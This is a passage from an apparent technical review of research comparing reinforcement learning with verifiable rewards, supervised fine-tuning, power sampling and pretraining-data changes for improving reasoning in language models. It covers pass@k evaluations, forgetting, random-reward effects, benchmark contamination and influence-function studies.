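Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. The average reward is then 0.41. By GRPO's formula, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.4, so sound reasoning becomes more common although nobody checks the reasoning itself. The argument fails when a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more reliably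 than sound reasoning. In their own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model had at least one valid solution to a problem, but only for a few problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more attempts, using a judge that makes mistakes. Yue and colleagues still saw the base model overtake the trained model in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. The CoT-Pass@K results show that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on contest problems. They do not rule out amplification, since the trained model may be producing valid solutions that the base model would also find with more than 1,024 attempts.

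### Longer and broader training

Another objection is that the trained models in these comparisons had received too little reinforcement learning, and mostly on mathematics. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA made this argument for ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for much longer than usual on several kinds of task. To keep the model exploring, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy (a KL penalty) and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. They reported that the trained model showed reasoning patterns the starting model had not.

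*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models. It recorded whether each model solved each problem at least once, rather than comparing averages. The models were allowed up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics, up to 16,384 on a collection of puzzles and up to 2,048 on other tasks, including science and programming.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
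|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some problems will be gained or lost by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. If training had changed nothing, though, gains and losses would be about equal. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, but ProRL's losses outnumber its gains by too much for chance to explain. Most of AceReason-Nemotron-7B's net loss was outside mathematics, but Skywork-OR1-7B lost 34 mathematics problems and gained only 2. Yang confirmed no loss for either model on competition problems, though with 128 attempts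 per problem instead of several thousand.

Results differed widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model was right in 12% of attempts and ProRL in 96%, but both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. When the task was to count animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Of the 48 problems that ProRL newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. This partly supports Liu's objection. Broader training enabled the model to solve some new problems, mostly of kinds on which the starting model was weak, but the model also lost the ability to solve more than three times as many.

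*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on ten algorithmic tasks. A variant of RLVR raised average pass@16 from 29.4% to 64.8%, and from zero to 53.1% on puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The zero is based on only 16 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, which is too few to show that the ability is new. On graph colouring, the weaker model needed 2,048 attempts to catch up.

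### Whether a large k matters

The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer and cannot check many, because it gains 8 to 11 points at k = 1 and loses only 2 at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to diagnose what a model can solve, and that 128 or even 1,024 attempts are practical. They concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Any claim that a problem is within the base model's reach therefore always assumes a limit on attempts, and the choice of limit partly determines the conclusion.

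Large k also has practical uses in programming, where tests can pick out a correct answer. Further training also depends on rare successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard RLVR to problems on which every attempt fails. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 2% to zero, the model can no longer recover by practising on that problem with the same method.

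### Getting more from the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which favours complete responses that the base model already considers likely. It aims to draw each response with a probability proportional to

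p(response)^α

where p is the probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. They used α = 4.

Power sampling raises the probability of each whole solution to the power α, while lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin with A, which leads to one solution with probability 40%, or with B, which leads to three solutions with an overall probability of 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so A is more likely. The equivalent low temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, giving A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of 0.6², or 0.36, so B is more likely.

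Computing the weights of all possible responses is infeasible, so the algorithm approximates them. It writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It always keeps the rewrite if its target weight, divided by the chance of proposing it, is higher than the old version's. Otherwise, it keeps the rewrite only some of the time. After ten trials, it moves to the next block. On MATH-500, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

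| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | Phi-3.5-mini, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which was not part of GRPO's training. Its pass@k also stayed above both GRPO's and the base model's, until it converged with the base model's as k grew. But sampling at a low temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounts for two thirds of GRPO's gain for Qwen on MATH-500. And GRPO made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, so power sampling's lead there is weak evidence about how it compares with well-run reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces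 a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.1%, the baseline at a temperature of 0.6, to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, it did not consistently outperform always choosing the most likely token. Long solutions seem to be part of the difficulty, since power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition or without an answer.

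### What the first words do

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response. Making Olmo-3-7B begin with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

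The researchers chose each of these openings from 20 that the model was already likely to write. They kept the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most, without looking at correct answers. Longer responses don't explain the gain, because some openings led to responses twice as long and scored worse than no fixed opening.

Reinforcement learning had much the same effect, raising the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The models before and after training differed most in their first two tokens. When Wang and colleagues fixed the opening from the start, further GRPO training added little.

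The effect of the first word comes from the training data. In Olmo's mid-training corpus, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". The team repeated the last part of training after changing every "okay" to "chicken", and answers that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4%. These models had learned from worked examples to reason at length before any reinforcement learning, but they did not reliably start their answers in that style.

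Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the opening explains only part of the gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, while making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Wang and colleagues had matched reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 too, but with a larger model, a different training run and nearly four times the token limit.

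Zhang, Lu and colleagues then ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90% of the gain. When the base model used its own first choice at those points, after the same opening, accuracy was only 14.7%. The trained model's choices therefore improved accuracy beyond the benefit of sampling less randomly.

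The base model wrote 96% of the text, but this is weaker support for amplification than it seems, because a small change at each step can add up to solutions that the base model would hardly ever write. The average response had 6,217 tokens, so about 250 of them were borrowed. If the base model would have made each of those choices half the time, it would make all of them about once in 10⁷⁵ responses. This is not an estimate of its success rate, since other sets of choices would surely work too.

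### Random rewards and memorised problems

Reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can improve some models' math accuracy, which is hard for any account of reinforcement learning to explain. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, including when wrong answers were rewarded.

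Random rewards carry no information about which attempts are correct, so any improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, for example to 20% above its current value. That limit stops a token at 2% from rising above 2.4%, but it doesn't affect a token at 90%, which has no room to rise by a fifth. Over many random updates, this favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code, a method that works well for it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, without extracting any information from the rewards.

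Contamination is a rival explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the test problems in pretraining. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a newly made benchmark, and the effect of random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that its training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. But copies could still exist elsewhere in the corpus, and the reconstruction test used the test problems, not those training problems.

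Part of the gain may come from correcting how the model responds to the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* shows that the official chat format sharply lowers the Qwen base models' scores, so a comparison can start from an artificially low point. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. This difference appeared in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5-7B, which a purely Qwen-specific explanation would not predict. The instruction apparently elicited mathematical behaviour that even random updates could strengthen.

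In this setting, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's MATH-500 score nearly three quarters as much as correct rewards did, so a higher score is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason better. Correct rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same recipe and correct rewards, and both gained about 13 points on MATH-500. Families still differ in how readily they improve, partly because some base models already check their work and backtrack more often.

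Contamination also affects the comparisons at large k. A base model that was trained on a problem may reproduce its answer once in a few hundred attempts. Pass@k counts that problem as solved, so the base model appears able to reason through a wider range of problems than it can. Much of Yue's evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks. Wen and colleagues saw the trained model's advantage most clearly on AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended.

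## Imitating worked solutions compared with learning from rewards

Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, while models trained with RLVR lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. Imitation and reinforcement learning therefore seem to change a model in different ways. Several teams have fine-tuned copies of the same model with each method, then compared how well they perform on new tasks and how much they forget.

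### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay near the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, they are

SFT: −E[ log π(y | x) ], with y taken from the example solutions

RL: −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model itself

where A is the advantage. SFT raises the probability of another author's text, while reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of texts that the model already writes.

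Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to make a base model p always correct is to discard its wrong responses and scale up the rest:

q(y) = p(y) / p(correct) for each correct y, and 0 for the others

The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

KL(q ‖ p) = −log p(correct)

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution over correct responses is closer to p by this measure. For example, a base model might solve a problem using method A in 6% of attempts, method B in 2%, and a teacher's method C in 0.01%. Scaling up the correct responses gives A about 75% and B about 25%, with a divergence of 2.5. Training the model to write only C gives a divergence of 9.2, although both resulting models are always right.

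Under certain assumptions, policy gradient methods converge to the closest solution of this kind. Neural networks do not generally satisfy those assumptions, and real training runs can end up further away. For example, the formula keeps A and B in their original three-to-one ratio, but the models of Zhao and colleagues mostly converged on a single solution format.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of GRPO and SFT runs each at different settings. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Scores on these benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in the mathematics runs, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the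 benchmarks. SFT runs on the chemistry task with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same trade-off.

To find the cause, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to name any digit of the right parity, so that for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. How much it forgot about clothing depended closely on its KL divergence from the original network on the digit task. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation, compared with 71% in the language models. (The best predictor was KL(p ‖ q), the reverse of the divergence in the theorem, though in the small network the theorem's version did nearly as well.)

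SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when researchers wrote labels that were as close as possible to the model's own answers. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model. Forgetting depended on how far the target answers were from the model's own, and reinforcement learning has an advantage because it starts from the model's own answers.

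On the chemistry task, learning from failures had little effect on forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on another model's right and wrong answers gave results similar to SFT. In the rewrite-grammar experiment, however, GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on only the successful attempts because it also learned from failures. Learning from failures may therefore help a model learn new procedures without affecting how well it keeps old skills.

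Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use under two SFT settings. The setting with a lower learning rate (smaller weight updates) and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, or one of the 97 test questions, but kept 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, gentler SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

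*Retaining by Doing* (2025) had reported that lower learning rates reduced forgetting but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since smaller batches allow more updates in each pass. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO in only one setting. They mostly compared it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the example solution. That method also caused a lot of forgetting at some settings, even though it trains on the model's own text. Together, the results support the link between forgetting and distance from the original model, but also show that careful SFT can keep that distance small.

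### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply a skill under a new rule. In one task, the model combined the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

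The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power. The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, all under the new rule:

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
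| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Neither method trained the model on the new rule or required it to use the rule in the prompt. The starting model could already use relative directions, and SFT largely destroyed that ability. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from forgetting during SFT, and reinforcement learning improved results in the card game by only 3 to 3.5 points.

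The training conditions also differed. SFT used single perfect answers, while reinforcement learning let the model revise its answers after messages from a checker. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model could make ten attempts, but by only 0.48 when it could make one. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included errors and the checker's messages, and performance under the new rule still fell, though these examples used only the original rule.

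Later work suggests that how well SFT generalises depends on the variety of its examples. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which SFT on written reasoning with diverse prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that, with the same total number of samples, SFT on a suitable mix of sources can match or beat reinforcement learning.

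### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. They then averaged the model's scores over four benchmarks of each kind:

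| Benchmarks | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both versions got better at other kinds of reasoning, but SFT more than halved the average score on the remaining tasks. Part of this drop may reflect a change in style. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model added "Wait", "Hmm" and other words from long mathematical solutions. Its score on a benchmark about recognising false statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing between true and false would score about 50%, so the model was probably no longer answering in the form the test required.

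The same team also compared more than 20 released models. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning kept their general abilities better than the SFT models, but there were exceptions. Relative to its gain in mathematics, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement learning model, lost about as much on tasks that need little reasoning as LIMO-32B, an SFT model, did.

The controlled experiment used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning. SFT also lasted only one and a half passes over the data, or about 140 updates, to match the reinforcement learning run. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping so early can be misleading. They trained the same base model on 20,480 verified mathematics solutions, also generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass, they too found large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer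 to other tasks.

With further training, most of these scores recovered and then exceeded the base model's. After eight passes, accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 63.3%, up from 44.1% for the base model. The programming score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. The model's responses first grew very long, with repeated unproductive detours, then became shorter as accuracy recovered.

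This recovery depended on the data and the base model. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced programming accuracy to 20.4%, and weaker base models gained less from the good solutions. Resistance to harmful requests also got worse. Ren and colleagues' main experiments show that mathematical SFT can improve other abilities, but they did not include reinforcement learning, so they don't show that SFT does this as well as reinforcement learning would.

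The advice of Ren and colleagues also seems to conflict with that of Joshi and colleagues, because early transfer was even weaker at a lower learning rate. But the two teams had different goals. Ren's team wanted a base model to learn a long, unfamiliar style of reasoning, while Joshi's team wanted a model to learn a narrower task without losing what it could already do.

### How the comparisons favour one side

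Shenfeld and colleagues compared learning rates more fairly than Huan's team did, because they tried overlapping ranges for both methods. But in mathematics, they trained their 3-billion-parameter SFT model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with a very different style. By their own theory, training on solutions so different from the model's own should cause more forgetting. SFT might have done better with solutions closer to the smaller model's style.

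The amount of data is also hard to equalise. In the same study, GRPO used 64 attempts at each problem, while SFT used one solution. The model therefore trained on far more text per problem with reinforcement learning, but it had to find solutions that SFT provided in full. A fair comparison could mean equal numbers of problems, samples or updates, or equal computing power.

### A thousand examples and a strong teacher

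LIMO and s1 are versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on only about a thousand worked solutions, and both did well on competition mathematics. So few examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics. More likely, they teach it when to use knowledge it already has, by reasoning at length, checking its work and trying other approaches. This would be amplification of existing ability, even though the worked solutions came from another model.

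Ren and colleagues found evidence for this with long solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle that requires only simple arithmetic. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on these solutions alone raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%. In a separate test, the model reached 61.7% after training on 2,500 mathematics solutions eight times each, but only 48.0% after the same number of updates on 20,000 solutions used once each. The survey of reasoning SFT cites a more extreme case, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

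Such small sets work only if the model already has the necessary skills. The Countdown solutions raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Huan and colleagues tested released models and found that the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, a successor to s1, improved on reasoning outside mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter version got worse.

Training a smaller model on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, can work better than training it with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek found this when it compared distillation from R1 with direct reinforcement learning, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes it for relatively small models. This fits the theory of coverage, because the stronger model's solutions can help even on problems that the small model never solves.

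But this comparison is unequal too, because R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a much larger model. Distillation passes on the results of that training without repeating it, so it is a good choice for developers with access to a strong teacher, but it cannot explain how the teacher acquired its ability.

### SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning

Most developers use SFT first and then reinforcement learning. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced poorly structured answers that mixed languages, and that starting with some SFT fixed these problems. Chu and colleagues' runs without SFT all failed because the base model's output was rambling and the checker could not find an answer to reward.

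Running SFT after reinforcement learning can undo what the model has learned. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) cites substantial losses from this order and suggests that SFT's larger weight changes overwrite those made by reinforcement learning. Such losses are not inevitable, since the developers of the largest K2-Horizon model finished with SFT.

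Too much SFT can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a heavily overfitted model, it could not restore the model's performance under the new rule. The survey of reasoning SFT cites evidence that SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when the base model is strong.

Qu describes work by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which models with higher accuracy after SFT sometimes ended up worse after the same reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples predicted the final result much better than accuracy after SFT did.

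For example, suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while a second solves each problem in 40% of attempts. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 40%. But in a group of 16 attempts at the same problem, its attempts either all succeed or all fail, so GRPO gets no training signal. More than 99.9% of the second model's groups contain both successes and failures, and it could eventually learn to solve every problem reliably.

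### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is complete

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with GRPO, SFT, or SFT followed by GRPO.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO alone raised pass@1 on school word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though the model had seen none of the SFT solutions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve because of their random starting conditions, and the researchers reported the successful ones.

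GRPO alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, as is usual, it greatly increased pass@32, and GRPO then lowered it slightly while improving pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the SFT stage, which has already shown the model solutions to the same problems. However, both routes ended with similar pass@32, so the order mainly affected which stage produced the gain.

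SFT normally used one solution per problem. When it used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem on average, SFT alone achieved higher pass@8 and pass@32 than GRPO. On harder competition problems, GRPO alone did worse than SFT followed by GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining narrowed that gap, and GRPO alone then matched SFT alone.

SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO left them almost unchanged. But SFT's learning rate was 40 times higher, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate might have avoided much of the loss. Averaging the updates from SFT and GRPO at every step gave the highest pass@32 among the methods that used one solution per problem. It also preserved general abilities, but its pass@1 was lower.

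The claim that narrowing appears only after SFT is hard to reconcile with other evidence. When Yue and colleagues, and later Yang, applied GRPO directly to Qwen base models, the trained models still fell behind at large k. Qwen's pretraining data may have included enough worked solutions to have much the same effect as SFT. Bansal's models might also have fallen behind beyond 32 attempts, the most the team counted.

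## Changing the pretraining data

When Bansal's team added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining, the model did better on competition problems after reinforcement learning alone. The contrast between Qwen and Llama models, including Qwen's odd gains from random rewards, also suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the pretraining data. Researchers study this by tracing a finished model's answers back to individual documents, or by changing the documents and training a new model.

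### Tracing answers to documents

The direct way to measure what a document contributed is to remove it, repeat pretraining and see how the probability of an answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model instead:

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_document

Each g is a gradient, a list showing how the loss on that text changes as each weight changes. The score is positive when learning the document and learning the answer would change the weights in similar ways. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it reduces the influence of changes that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

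Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million passages from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

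For factual questions, the 500 most influential passages included the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the sample contained the results of many of the intermediate steps. The high-ranking passages for these questions showed a method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included a passage that gave the calculation as code or a formula, such as a JavaScript function containing (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, while the influential passages for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

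Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures and applied them to new numbers, rather than retrieving stored solutions. The pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, so similar wording does not explain it. The evidence has two important gaps. The sample covered only part of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it, though the researchers think this is unlikely. The researchers also tested the influence scores by retraining only on fine-tuning data. In that test, removing the most influential examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

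### Checking the scores by retraining

Later studies have tested influence scores on models small enough to pretrain again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For cases that only the full model learned, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. Up to 86% did for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% did for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A document's high influence score on a factual question is therefore weak evidence that it states the fact.

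That study did not cover reasoning, but *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested multistep arithmetic in models of 86 and 152 million parameters, trained on equal parts web text and arithmetic. The training problems involved multiplying and then adding, while the test problems involved adding and then multiplying. The scoring method follows the actual training updates, whereas the method of Ruis and colleagues uses only the final weights. The researchers checked it by removing sets of passages, retraining, and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. Over the smaller model's whole training run, the correlation was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

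Even accurate scores for individual passages held for only one training run. With a different random seed, the ranking of passages was unrelated to the first, though the same types of passage had the strongest effects. Ruis's finding about methods and facts is therefore safer than any claim about a particular document. This support is indirect, because Lee and colleagues used a different method on far smaller models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

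Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. Lee and colleagues got a clearer answer by deleting whole types of passage partway through training. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems when they deleted random passages, 139 when they deleted code-style calculations, 126 when they deleted simple arithmetic facts, and none when they deleted worked examples. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so deleting them also removed practice with the format.

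*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next.

### Adding worked reasoning to pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, another way of processing sequences, so it is not a pure transformer. The baseline was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three versions, question-and-answer data with worked reasoning replaced 20% of that corpus, or about 200 billion tokens. This data was a large, varied set of uneven quality for one version, a small set of long, carefully selected solutions for another, and both sets for the third.

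All four then went through SFT on the small high-quality set. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The benchmarks after SFT were harder, so scores are comparable only within a column. The paper's claim that the advantage widens at every stage has the same problem, because it compares gaps measured on different tests.

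Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's SFT data to see whether it could catch up. The baseline's average rose to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three. They then used GRPO to train the baseline and the version with both sets. The baseline solved 12% of AIME 2024 problems, and the other version solved 45%. The gap was smaller on the much easier GSM8K problems, at 84% against 93%.

The researchers conclude that SFT cannot replace reasoning data in pretraining, but their experiment shows only that doubling the SFT data was not enough. They did not later train the baseline on enough reasoning data to match the 200 billion tokens that the other versions had received.

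Data quality mattered more in SFT than in pretraining. The three versions with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set, but only 31.5 after SFT on the large, varied set. Adding the high-quality set to the large one in pretraining made no difference before SFT, but raised scores by 4.3 points after it. This could be a benefit of better data that appears only after SFT, as the researchers suggest, or it could come from familiarity, since the SFT examples came from the same set.

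### Repairing a base model with mid-training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, trained a base model on a large amount of additional data after its initial pretraining. They first ran the same GRPO training on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen improved steadily and wrote longer solutions. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely improved.

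They then trained Llama on 20 billion more tokens before reinforcement learning, changing one part of the data at a time. Two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, raised the base model's scores by similar amounts, but reinforcement learning produced large gains only after training on MegaMath-Web-Pro. After training on FineMath-4plus, the model still fell into repetition. Replacing a tenth of the web text with long worked solutions helped further but made training unstable. A different prompt and a length limit that rose in stages fixed most of the instability. Short worked solutions helped only when the mixture also included a little data on following instructions.

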